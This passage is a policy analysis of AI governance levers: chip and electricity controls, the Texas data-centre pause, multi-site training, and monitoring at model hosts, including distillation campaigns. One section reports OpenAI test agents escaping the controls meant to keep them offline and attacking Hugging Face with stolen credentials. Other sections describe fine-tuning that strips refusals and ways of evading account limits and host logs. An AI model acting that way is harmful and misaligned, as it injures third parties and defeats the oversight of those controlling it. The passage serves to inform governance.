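Larger open-weight models are closer to the frontier. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that they lagged it by about four months. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks.

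These lags compare test scores, which can overstate how well open models perform in use. Developers may train on test questions by accident or prepare their models for well-known tests, and Epoch AI lists both among the limits of its price data. If developers of open models do either more than other developers, the true lag is longer. A model that can break into a practice network may still fail against a real network that people are defending.

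Even so, four months is too short for small developers to catch up through general progress in training methods. If that progress cuts the compute needed threefold a year, it cuts it by a factor of only about 1.4 in four months. The developers of the best open-weight models must therefore have nearly as much training compute as the leaders, better methods than the leaders, or outputs from the leaders' models to train on. If they rely on large amounts of compute, chip controls and training thresholds can still apply to them. Once a developer chooses to publish a model, however, controlling the chips that trained it no longer restricts access to it.

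### Who reaches new abilities first

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* why wider access does not mean that everyone catches up. Greater efficiency lets more people train a model with a given ability (their "access effect") and gives each developer a better model for the same compute (their "performance effect"). Those with the most compute also benefit from the performance effect, so they tend to reach new abilities first even while older ones spread.

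Suppose a new ability takes 10^26 FLOP of training, and training efficiency triples every year. A university that can use 10^24 FLOP will reach that ability after 4.2 years. By then, a company that still uses 10^26 FLOP can train a model that would originally have taken 10^28 FLOP, so it keeps its hundredfold advantage. In practice, leading companies' training runs have grown about fivefold a year, which widens the gap.

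Pilz and colleagues cite an earlier example of such efficiency gains from research on image recognition. The compute needed to match AlexNet, a program from 2012, fell by a factor of 44 in seven years, and large companies used these gains to build much better programs than AlexNet.

If the largest developers usually discover a dangerous ability first, governments can learn about it from a few companies and prepare before it spreads. Pilz and colleagues therefore want large developers to test their models for new risks and share what they find, and they want governments to prepare for dangerous abilities to become widely available.

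This account assumes that compute mostly determines what a model can do, but Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that training a powerful model also takes talented researchers. The account also concerns the cost of training, which someone who downloads a model does not have to pay. The ability in the example would take 4.2 years to come within the university's budget, but an open-weight release could make it available within months, so the time available for preparation would depend on what developers choose to publish.

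The leaders' advantage also protects people from only some dangers. A company with a stronger model can find and repair software flaws before attackers with weaker models exploit them, but it can do less about an old model that is already good enough to help someone design a pathogen.

### Holding the parameters without the chips

Toby Ord's work on inference scaling, which raised doubts about training thresholds, also contains an argument for chip controls. If a model gives its best answers only after a great deal of inference, its parameters are less useful on their own, because anyone who downloads or steals them also needs the chips to run the model at full strength.

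New abilities tend to start out expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of getting the best available score on their three tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because each further gain took longer reasoning or a larger model. They also cite OpenAI's run of o3 at a high setting on the ARC-AGI test, which cost about $3,000 per visual puzzle.

The cost of any particular ability, however, falls quickly. If prices fall five- to tenfold a year, a $3,000 task would cost between $3 and $24 after three years. Gundlach and colleagues found that a model limited to 10 cents a run could match the score a one-dollar model had reached on a mathematics test about three months earlier. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, models with small budgets improved much more slowly, and roughly half of the measured progress coincided with higher spending. Ord's argument is therefore stronger for some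 kinds of work than for others.

The reach of chip controls also depends on how many answers someone wants. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a rough estimate on a personal blog, puts the output of leading AI agents at about 100 tokens per second. At that speed, a single server would take about 28 hours to write ten million tokens of reasoning. That is slow for a chatbot but acceptable for someone with one important problem to solve, provided the model can make good use of so many tokens.

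Inference may not be expensive even at the frontier. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, compared models with people on the longest tasks that the models complete half the time. The models cost about 3% as much as human labour, and this share had not risen as the tasks got longer. This suggests that inference bills have grown because models are now given longer tasks. A criminal group that could afford to hire an expert could then afford the inference for the same work, although it would have to check the results and rerun the tasks that failed.

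In February 2026, Epoch AI examined Ord's related claim that high inference costs will persist. The author agreed that reinforcement learning makes new tasks possible largely by letting models make good use of longer outputs, and that harder tasks often need more steps. But he thought there was little data on how reinforcement learning scales, and that it had probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. Both points fit the price data, since the newest abilities stay expensive because they involve harder tasks, and efficiency gains then make them cheap within a year.

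Ord's argument implies that chip controls somewhat limit what people who obtain the newest models can do with them. That limit may last only months for a single user with a server, but it lasts longer for a thief who wants to offer a stolen model to millions of customers.

### One copy or a million

Because inference is cheap, chip controls can no longer prevent access to many capable models, but they can still limit large-scale use of those models. Whether they can limit a particular harm depends on how much inference that harm requires.

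Someone who wants help with a biological weapon, or with finding one serious flaw in widely used software, needs only a few good answers. At 5% utilisation, one H100 running gpt-oss-120b could write about 40,000 answers a day, each 10,000 tokens long, which is far more than such a person could read. A limit on chips would have to apply to single servers and desktop computers to prevent this use. Controls on who can obtain the model, or on the laboratory materials needed to act on its answers, are more likely to help.

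Other harms need a large but fixed amount of inference. For example, a government might want a model to read 10,000 tokens of private messages a day from each of 100 million people. With a model of 100 billion active parameters, this would take about 5,900 H100s at 40% utilisation, a rate that is realistic only because the model reads much more than it writes. With gpt-oss-120b, it would take about 300, fewer than half the number that restricted companies can rent at one site without a licence. Efficiency improves threefold a year, much faster than populations grow, so this kind of harm steadily comes within reach of smaller operators. Mass fraud and automated propaganda follow the same pattern because the number of people to deceive is also limited.

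Chip controls are most durable where success depends on having more inference than a rival, as it does for companies that use AI to speed up their own research, for armies and for whole economies. If efficiency triples for everyone, a country with ten times as many chips can still do ten times as much work. Cyberattacks depend only partly on having more inference. One copy of a model may be enough to find a flaw, but attacking thousands of organisations before they repair it takes many copies, and the defenders can also use AI to search for flaws.

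A large workforce of AI agents needs data centres. If each agent writes 100 tokens per second using a model with 100 billion active parameters, a million agents need about 200,000 H100s at 10% utilisation. At that rate, the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted worldwide in May 2026 could run about 100 million agents at once if they did nothing else. Estimates vary widely because they depend on model size and chip utilisation. The personal blog's figure for early 2026 was only 6.8 million full-time AI workers, while Epoch AI wrote in October that the data centres under construction could support more agents than the United States has workers.

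A single agent can run in an office, but the servers alone for a million agents would draw about 260 megawatts, seven times as much as the 29,000-chip training run in the earlier example.

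## How much control does electricity give?

A frontier training run and a million AI agents both need far more power than an ordinary building can draw, and they usually get it from companies that governments already regulate. A government could use electricity to detect a site, approve or block its construction, make computing more expensive, or shut the site down. Some of these uses work much better than others.

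### What power use reveals

An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server's power and a modest allowance for cooling. The 10^26 FLOP run in the earlier example, which used 29,000 H100s for 100 days, would therefore draw about 40 megawatts. San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). A utility would notice one customer drawing a twentieth of a city's demand. The 16 H100s that MIRI's draft agreement would leave unregistered draw only about 22 kilowatts, which would not stand out.

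Forty megawatts is a plausible power draw for a real training run. Google has not published how much compute it used to train Gemini 2.5, but Epoch AI guesses from the model's date that it took between 5 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Google's chips could have supplied that much compute in 100 days using 20 to 200 megawatts, and Epoch AI's central estimate is 40 megawatts.

A utility can notice a site of that size more easily than an outsider can. Epoch AI tracks American sites that will reach about 100 megawatts or more when complete, and uses a lower limit in other countries, so a 40-megawatt American site might not appear in its data.

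The largest sites now have much more power than the run in the example needs. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle had 1,037 megawatts of capacity for computing equipment, ahead of xAI's Colossus 2 with 946 and OpenAI's site at Abilene with 824. About 80% of these estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so this ranking could be wrong. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin is due to reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. If New Carlisle were full of H100s, it could finish the 10^26 FLOP run in under four days, or in 100 days with less than 4% of its power.

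A utility's meter cannot separate that 4% from the rest because it records only the total power used behind it. Epoch AI notes that training draws power fairly predictably, while inference and research fluctuate more, but the difference is harder to see at a site that does all three at once. Ordinary meters also take readings too infrequently to show the rhythm of training that Kimpson and colleagues' sealed meter is designed to detect.

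National and global totals are even less informative. The International Energy Agency estimates that the world's data centres, including those not used for AI, consumed 485 terawatt-hours in 2025. The run in the example would use about 97 gigawatt-hours, or one five-thousandth of that total.

### Permission to build

In the United States, requests to connect 200 megawatts or more to the grid take over 55 months to process, according to Epoch AI. Officials who approve connections can therefore affect how fast AI capacity grows. In Texas, officials stopped approving connections in 2026.

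The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid for most of the state. Large consumers had asked it for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record demand, and about 90% of the requests came from data centres, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026). Some of those data centres will never be built, because developers can apply in several places and build in one. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025) is meant to reduce the number of requests by requiring applicants for more than 75 megawatts to pay at least $100,000 for a first study, show that they control the land and disclose any similar request elsewhere in Texas.

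On 3 August 2026 Texas Governor Greg Abbott told the grid operator, ERCOT, and the state's utility commission to stop connecting new data centres until they had audited the applicants. He asked for details of each project's finances, owners, power and water use, and effects on its neighbours, but not of what its computers would be used for. The order applied to cryptocurrency mines and cloud storage as well as AI.

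The audit covers 250 to 300 of the more than 1,800 projects in the queue (Cobler, 2026, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*). Those projects alone would need about 200 gigawatts, more than twice the record demand. Any project that fails the audit or does not respond loses its place in the first group (Inside Climate News, *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*). The pause could affect ERCOT's next long-term demand forecast and its grid reliability assessment (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*).

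In September Abbott stopped environmental permits for data centres too. The state's automated filing system kept approving some construction permits until two advocacy groups noticed, and the environmental agency then suspended 17 approvals. Abbott lost his bid for re-election on 3 November, and the agency had resumed issuing permits by 16 November, according to Mesa (2026), in *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*.

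This did not end the whole freeze, though some coverage treated it that way. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* makes clear that the agency handles air pollution and stormwater, not grid connections. ERCOT planned to publish its findings on 10 December, and the first group of connections was on hold until mid-December. Abbott's successor, Gina Hinojosa, takes office on 19 January 2027 and has promised a moratorium on new permits until the legislature passes new protections.

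Lawyers could not tell whether the August pause covered data centres that generate all their own electricity. The National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification* (2026) says such sites "may not be subject" to it, and K&L Gates' *Texas Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending a Statewide Audit* (2026) leaves the question open. Texas has plenty of gas, and some developers had already decided to build their own power plants. Latitude Media argues that the pause encourages more developers to leave the grid.

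One of the first air permits after the freeze went to a gas plant for SpaceX's proposed data centre at Starbase. Its 35 turbines would produce about 750 megawatts, enough to power eighteen runs like the one in the example at once. A developer with its own turbines avoids the grid operator but still needs an air permit, so the state keeps some influence. Very large sites also need a major gas pipeline. When Epoch AI examined the question, it knew of no planned AI data centre with more than a gigawatt of off-grid power.

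New York has also restricted building, stopping data centre projects above 50 megawatts for a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Texas lifts freeze on 1,800+ data center projects in Greg Abbott U-turn*. Mesa reports that American voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres on 3 November, and that 40 of the results favoured restrictions or went against development.

These measures respond to electricity bills, water use, noise and pollution. Hinojosa wants developers to use union labour and show that households will not pay more for power or water. A developer could meet these conditions and still train a dangerous model. New York's limit also allows a large training run, since 50 megawatts can power about 36,000 H100s, which could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 80 days. A moratorium on new sites does not affect the gigawatt sites that are already running.

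A moratorium can still slow the growth of total computing power, and so of large-scale inference as well as training, but only in the places that adopt it. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and has long-distance lines that carry over 10 gigawatts, while the highest-capacity American corridors carry 6 to 7. Chinese developers are mainly short of chips, so if the United States alone restricted power for AI, it would hold back its own companies without changing China's main shortage.

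### A 10-gigawatt run without a 10-gigawatt site

Local limits would have more effect if the largest training runs had to take place at one site. Epoch AI worked out in detail how a company could split a 10-gigawatt run across multiple sites. No single American power plant could supply that much power.

The design uses 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States that stand idle much of the time. Each has between about 300 and 800 megawatts to spare. Rock Springs in Maryland, which has the most, produces only 2% of the electricity it could in a year. The company would build a data centre near each plant and connect the data centres in a ring with 4,800 kilometres of private fibre-optic cable.

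Together the sites would hold about 3.7 million Nvidia Blackwell chips, in 51,000 racks of 72. At 30% utilisation they could perform about 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days, a hundred times the training compute of Grok 4. Epoch AI imagines using that compute to train a model with 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active for each token, on 2,000 trillion tokens.

This run would combine the results of all the sites after every batch of text, unlike the low-communication methods that volunteers use over the internet. Whether that is practical depends on how long a batch takes. Larger batches mean fewer exchanges, but beyond a certain size, the extra text in each batch does little to improve the model. Extrapolating from published experiments, Epoch AI estimates that the largest useful batch is 1.1 billion tokens. At that size, the run would need about 1.8 million batches, and the sites would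 have to process one every 4.8 seconds to finish in 100 days.

Epoch AI allows 5% of that time, or about 250 milliseconds, for the exchange. The time needed has two main parts:

Exchange time ≈ cable length × delay per kilometre + size of the update ÷ bandwidth

Light in a fibre takes 5 microseconds per kilometre, so it travels the full 4,800 kilometres in 24 milliseconds. At 16 bits per parameter, the update is about 1.15 million gigabits. A link of 6 million gigabits per second carries that in about 190 milliseconds, so the whole exchange takes less than 220 milliseconds. Even if the chips were idle during every exchange, the run would take at most five days longer.

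Such a link would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a cable under the Atlantic, but would add less than 0.2% to the cost of the project. Epoch AI puts the fibre at $290 million and the switches at $120 million. Building the data centres would cost about $90 billion, and the racks another $150 billion.

The plan would need nearly all the spare capacity of the 23 plants, which totals just over 10 gigawatts, and Epoch AI doubts that these particular plants could spare that much. They exist to meet peaks in demand, and the data centres would have to cut back at those times. The company would also need permits in many states, and every extra link could fail. Epoch AI expects companies to build single campuses for as long as they can get the power, and to split training runs between sites only when they can't.

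The calculation nonetheless shows that limiting the electricity at each site does not necessarily limit a training run spread across several sites. A regulator that wanted to cap a run's electricity would have to add up the power of all the linked sites, as the Bureau of Industry and Security does with chip capacity in its rule on rented chips. The fibre between the sites could help the regulator find them, because a 4,800-kilometre trench is hard to hide.

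A cap in megawatts also loosens over time, because newer chips do more with the same electricity. Based on the specifications Epoch AI uses, a rack of Blackwell chips performs about 1.8 times as many operations per unit of energy as a server of H100s, the previous generation. The 40-megawatt run would need about 23 megawatts on the newer chips. If better training methods also cut the compute needed to a third each year, a developer could reach the same result two years later with about 2.5 megawatts. To keep up, a regulator would have to lower the cap repeatedly, and it would cover more and more ordinary data centres.

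### Why a tax on power would do little

At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for an H100 costs about 11 cents an hour. The chip itself costs about a dollar an hour if its owner paid $35,000 and uses it constantly for four years. The 10^26 FLOP run would use about $7.8 million of electricity, on chips worth a billion dollars.

Power is an even smaller part of the price for a customer who rents. Cruz gives a rental price of $50 an hour for a server with eight B200 chips. If each chip draws as much power as one in a Blackwell rack, the server uses about $1.74 of electricity an hour. A tenfold increase in the price of power would make the rental about 31% more expensive if the owner passed on the full cost. A government would need to tax electricity at about 79 cents per kilowatt-hour, ten times its price, to double an H100's hourly cost to its owner. A tax that covered only grid power would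 give developers another reason to buy turbines.

A tax on the equipment would be more effective. Each Blackwell rack costs about $3 million and uses about $137,000 of electricity a year, so a 5% purchase tax would cost the owner more than a year of electricity does. Texas has done the opposite since 2015, exempting large data centres from its sales tax for 20 years. Twenty-three state senators now support repealing that exemption.

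One answer uses too little energy for an electricity tax to discourage anybody. By the report's earlier arithmetic, an H100 at 10% utilisation takes 20 seconds and about 8 watt-hours to generate a 10,000-token answer with a model of 100 billion active parameters. A 500-token reply uses about 0.4 watt-hours. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b would use about 0.8 watt-hours for the 10,000-token answer, even at 5% utilisation. These figures are calculated from chip speeds, and actual energy use depends heavily on how many requests a server handles at once.

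Letting the larger model reason for ten million tokens about a single dangerous problem would cost about 62 cents in electricity, or less than $7 with the 79-cent tax. A service that gave 100 million people ten long answers a day would draw about 320 megawatts around the clock. A power shortage could therefore limit such a service, even though the price of power would not.

### Switching a site off

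Cutting power has an advantage over controls built into chips because it works on chips of any age or make. The operator cannot defeat it by changing software, and the utility does not need access to data or code. If inspectors found an illegal training run and the company refused to stop it, disconnecting the site would be an obvious last resort.

Texas already requires utilities to be able to reduce the supply to large customers that connect to the high-voltage grid after 2025. Under Senate Bill 6, utilities must install any equipment this needs before the connection goes live. They can make these reductions during "firm load shed", when the grid is so short of power that ERCOT orders cuts to avoid a wider collapse. Critical industrial sites and gas facilities are exempt.

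The law also gives ERCOT a milder option for sites above 75 megawatts whose generators can cover at least half of their demand. Once ERCOT has used almost all the reserves it can buy on the market, it may have the utility order these customers to either start their generators or use less power. ERCOT must also set up a program that pays large customers who volunteer to cut their demand in an emergency, with at least 24 hours' notice. According to Utility Dive, volunteers could switch to backup generation instead of reducing their operations.

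All of these powers are for protecting the grid. Senate Bill 6 does not let ERCOT disconnect a data centre because of what its chips are computing, although a legislature could allow that later, and the same equipment would work.

Developers may willingly accept emergency power cuts. Epoch AI cites research by Norris and colleagues (2025), who found that the American grid could take on 76 gigawatts of new data centres if they agreed to reduce their use for about 22 hours a year, or 0.25% of the time. Developers benefit from agreeing because they get connected years earlier, and total AI capacity grows faster as a result.

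Cutting the power would be a crude way to stop one training run at a large site. At New Carlisle, the run in the example would use less than 4% of the capacity, and disconnecting the site would also cut off everyone using the rest. At a cloud company's site, those users could include hospitals and banks. A government would do better to order the operator to stop the run, as long as the operator obeys.

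An operator that disobeyed could run on its backup generators. If New Carlisle had enough backup for half of its demand, it could shut down everything else and have more than ten times the power the forbidden run needs. The government would also have to stop fuel deliveries, or the gas supply if the site had its own turbines, and sending police to the site would probably be no harder.

A power cut also leaves saved models intact. Developers save a training run's progress regularly because chips often fail, so they could resume from the last saved version when the power returned, or copy it to another site and continue there. If someone has already copied a finished model elsewhere, a cut at one data centre stops only the copies running there. An eight-chip server that can hold a trillion-parameter model draws about 11 kilowatts including cooling, which a portable generator can supply.

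## What can be controlled where models are served to users?

The company that serves a model to users, called the host, can refuse one question or close one account without affecting other customers, whereas cutting the power to a data centre stops everyone who uses it. The host may be the model's developer or a cloud company, such as Amazon, that offers other developers' models.

A host receives vast numbers of small inference requests, often sent by programs rather than people, and each may occupy a chip for only seconds. A company that rents out chips for training instead gets one long, large order from a customer, such as the 70 million H100-hours in the earlier example. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that researchers have not worked out how customer checks designed for a few large, identifiable buyers would work for inference requests.

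### What a host can see and do

Every request reaches the host through an account. The host can record who holds the account, the time, origin and content of the request, and how many tokens the model read and wrote. Ansari found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all count tokens, including the hidden tokens a model writes while reasoning. A host can therefore see which customers rely on heavy inference scaling.

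Hosts also limit how much each customer can use. In May 2026 Anthropic allowed customers on its lowest tier 50 requests and 30,000 input tokens a minute, and those on its fourth tier 4,000 requests and up to ten million tokens. Hosts filter out some requests and answers, and they can suspend the accounts of customers who break their rules.

However, a provider can rarely tell what a request is for from that request alone. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. An ordinary office worker might send the same prompt. Anthropic became suspicious because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, whose owners were collecting the answers to train another model. Someone who splits a dangerous project into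 harmless-looking questions is hard to detect for the same reason.

### Twenty mechanisms

Ansari lists six mechanisms for monitoring inference, seven for verifying what a host reports and seven for enforcing rules. For fifteen of the twenty, at least one large host already uses the underlying technology commercially. Ansari expects two more to be ready in two to three years and thinks another two need five to ten years of research. The last, measuring the energy each request uses, is only an idea so far. These ratings of technical readiness don't measure whether the mechanisms would withstand someone determined to defeat them.

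Customer checks link requests to a person or company. For inference, they are usually weaker than the know-your-customer checks researchers have proposed for large compute orders. Hosts confirm that an account is genuine but don't always establish who controls it. Anthropic, for instance, collects identity documents only in certain circumstances.

Usage budgets limit how many requests or tokens a customer can use, and a regulator could tighten them without new hardware. A budget could stop a customer from using ten million tokens on one problem, as in Toby Ord's example of extreme inference scaling, unless the customer split the work across several accounts. It would do little to stop someone who needs only a few ordinary answers. Even Anthropic's lowest tier allows up to 72,000 short requests a day.

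A regulator that has approved one version of a model may also want proof that the host is serving that version. Protected hardware could provide this by taking a digital fingerprint of the model and software it has loaded and signing the fingerprint with a secret key. It would then send the signed fingerprint to an inspector, who would compare it with the approved version's fingerprint. Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips support this kind of protected computing, but none of the four hosts offered it for the models they serve. Ansari thinks the hosts could offer it within two to three years.

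A mathematical proof could replace the trusted hardware, but producing one for a frontier model would take far too much computing. Anthropic and Google already sign their models' reasoning so that, when a customer sends it back, they can check that nobody has altered it. An outside inspector can't verify these signatures independently.

Logs that span accounts let a host find patterns that no single request reveals. OpenAI normally keeps its abuse-detection logs for 30 days, but lets approved customers opt out of having their requests stored. Google keeps its abuse-detection logs for 90 days. When Google serves certain advanced models, including some of Anthropic's, it keeps requests and answers for 60 days regardless of the developer's policy. A customer's privacy can therefore depend on which company hosts the model.

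### Who could defeat them

Ansari also judged each of the twenty mechanisms against twelve kinds of opponent, one for each combination of four roles and three levels of resources. The table shows how many mechanisms he considers adequate when the opponent is a user or the host.

| Opponent's resources | Adequate against a user | Adequate against a host |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 13 | 9 |
| Medium | 6 | 2 |
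| High, such as a state | 3 | 0 |

A state that runs a model in its own data centre controls the logs, filters and limits, so it can switch them off or falsify the logs. Ansari rates seventeen mechanisms inadequate against such a host and three partly effective: proof from protected hardware, signed records and usage limits. The rating for usage limits seems generous. Ansari reasons that the state would still need a commercial platform to reach commercial scale, but a state that wants a model for its army or police doesn't need one.

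He concludes that hardware controls have to cover what inference controls cannot. Some inference controls also depend on hardware. For example, a host's records show which region it sent a request to, but not where the chip that answered it was located. A rule that inference must stay within a country would therefore need something like the location checks proposed for exported chips.

Controls on hosts may still be the most useful kind for countries without large data centres. These countries have no training runs to regulate, but they can set conditions for services offered to their residents. Ansari argues that much of the world has real influence over AI only where models are served to users.

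His ratings are one author's judgements. A second rater checked seven of the twenty readiness ratings, agreed with five, and rated the other two, signed records and the monitoring of models' written reasoning, one step less ready. Accepting both corrections would reduce the number of ready mechanisms from fifteen to thirteen. A standard measure of agreement was 0.74 with partial credit for near misses and 0.53 without it, though seven items are too few for either figure to mean much. The second rater did not check the 240 judgements about opponents, which matter more for policy. The evidence about hosts also comes largely from their own documentation, which describes what they offer but not how well it works.

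### The attack on Hugging Face

Hosts find serious misuse in their records. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. Anthropic selected the most notable cases, so the report can't show how much misuse the company missed or how quickly it usually responds.

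An incident in July 2026 shows how slow a host can be. Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website distributes AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were undergoing internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards when they got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. METR, a research institute that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

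OpenAI was in a better position to notice the attack than any outside regulator would be, because its own models were running in its own research environment and customer privacy did not limit monitoring. Yet Hugging Face detected the attack and disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, writes that OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

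*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) dates the agent actions that Hugging Face recovered to 9 to 13 July. OpenAI thus identified its agents eleven days after the first of these actions and a week after the last. It later conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

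Central hosting helped once OpenAI understood what had happened, because the company could revoke credentials and pause work on its models. Nobody could have done that for copies running on strangers' computers. But central hosting did not ensure that anyone noticed the problem in time. A legal duty to report serious incidents also depends on the company noticing them.

This was internal research, so it did not test the filters and account limits that apply to customers. It does show that rules about customers leave out an important user, the developer. By the earlier estimate, experiments and internal use take up more than half of a leading developer's compute.

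### Copying a model through its answers

A customer can reproduce some of a hosted model's abilities without obtaining its parameters by training another model on its answers. Developers routinely use this technique, called distillation, on their own models. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* uses the term "adversarial distillation" for systematically distilling someone else's model without permission.

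In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, of copying its Claude models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with MiniMax responsible for over 13 million of the exchanges. Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

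OpenAI reported a similar campaign on 30 September that dated back to the first week of July. According to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*, OpenAI saw up to 16,000 requests of one type from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and later found over 15,000 users sending similar prompts. OpenAI had stopped the campaign by 28 July. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* also describes a case from Anthropic's September report, in which Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in ten days.

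Dividing the requests by the accounts shows why limits on each customer did not prevent this:

| Campaign | Requests | Accounts or users | Average for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers, reported by Anthropic in February | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | About 670 |
| Moonshot, ten days, reported by Anthropic in September | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 56 |
| OpenAI's case, 24 and 25 July | Up to 16,000 | Over 4,000 | Fewer than 4 |

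A customer on Anthropic's lowest tier could send 670 short requests in 15 minutes. A limit strict enough to stop these campaigns would make the service useless to ordinary customers. Anthropic identified the campaigns by features the accounts had in common, such as repetitive prompts, shared payment methods and coordinated timing.

Banning the accounts had a limited effect. Others replaced them within hours, according to Just Security, and one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once while mixing the copying with unrelated requests. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) warns that the companies also spread their requests across several providers so that no single provider can detect the whole operation. Providers therefore have to compare records, just as cloud companies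 would to detect a training run divided among them. Anthropic and OpenAI say they share what they find with other companies and the government.

The accusers have a commercial interest in these claims, and the evidence they have published varies. Anthropic says it matched account data to individual researchers at DeepSeek and to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. OpenAI linked a core group of users to Moonshot but, as Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, offered no hard evidence. In July Moonshot denied making its Kimi K3 model by distillation. It released K3 on 16 July, so the surge in requests eight days later can't have contributed to that version. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* notes that the American developers are themselves accused of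 training on other people's data without permission.

Rules based on compute largely fail to cover this kind of copying. The answers were generated on Anthropic's servers. Even if each of the 16 million answers had 10,000 tokens and came from a model with 100 billion active parameters, generating them all would take about 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.3% of the EU's training threshold.

Anthropic argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for export controls, because large-scale distillation also requires advanced chips. Training the new model does require them, but a company needs only money and accounts to collect the original model's answers. Chip controls can limit the size of the model a copier trains, but the host has to protect the answers. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, doubts that the United States can stop distillation. He reports that in June, four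 months after its first accusations, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest such campaign yet.

### When the model leaves the host

All these controls depend on requests passing through a host. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own hardware needs no account and faces no filter, log or usage limit. Some of these models can run on a desktop computer. Copying can add to the models available outside these controls if the copier publishes the new model. Anthropic warns that such copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

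Fine-tuning can change how a model behaves even while a host still runs it. Ansari cites research by Qi and colleagues showing that it can remove a model's learned tendency to refuse harmful requests. Controls outside the model may survive fine-tuning. Software that restricts which tools an agent can use still works unless the person who modified the model also controls that software. Separate filters, account limits and suspension keep working as long as the model stays on the host's servers.

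Ansari gives little credit to these outside controls. He rates output filtering inadequate against a fine-tuner with medium resources, because he judges each mechanism as a whole and assumes that retraining can get around it. That rating is fair for a downloaded model but too pessimistic when a customer fine-tunes through the developer's own service, because the developer can still screen every answer with a separate program.

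Ansari's rating of capability tests, by contrast, is too high. He considers them adequate against fine-tuners with any level of resources, because a new test would reveal that the model had changed. But a fine-tuner could skip the test or submit a different model, and he marks the rating for reconsideration.

When someone runs a downloaded model on rented chips, the cloud company can still check the customer's identity and end the contract, but it normally sees only how many chip-hours the customer uses, not what they ask the model. If the user owns the chips, no cloud company can apply even these controls. The remaining protection must come from those the user is trying to harm or needs help from, such as a website that checks logins or a supplier that checks who is buying laboratory materials. For example, Hugging Face revoked its stolen credentials without knowing whose agents had used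 them, and it could have done the same if the agents had been running on a downloaded model.

### Reading people's requests

Monitoring requests to a model can mean reading what people ask about their health, marriages or legal troubles, whereas monitoring a training run means measuring a company's machines. Ansari considers monitoring requests closer to the surveillance of communications than to financial reporting. He finds it unresolved whether privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation would allow monitoring detailed enough to enforce rules on inference.

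Providers can apply many controls without reading what users send or what the model writes back. They can count tokens, limit usage and check identities, and shared payment methods and timing can help them find networks of false accounts. But someone who wants help with a pathogen may send only a few short requests from an ordinary account, and only the content of those requests would reveal the intent. Against harms that take little inference, providers therefore most need to monitor content, which is the most intrusive kind of monitoring.

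Automated filters reduce the intrusion because no person reads most requests, but if misuse is rare, most of their flags will be wrong, as with secret training. Suppose a host receives a billion requests a day, and one in a million is dangerous. A filter that caught 99% of the dangerous requests and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest would find 990 dangerous ones and flag about a million innocent ones. If employees reviewed every flag, they would read about a thousand harmless requests for each dangerous one. The host could review only accounts with repeated flags, but it would miss someone who makes a single dangerous request.

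Hosts already filter requests and store many of them, so a legal duty to monitor would partly formalise what they do by choice. The main change would be who can demand the results. As with the monitoring of compute customers, US courts might treat a company that searches on the government's orders as an agent of the state. A law could reduce this risk by requiring hosts to run filters and keep logs for a fixed period, while letting officials see a customer's requests only with a court's permission.

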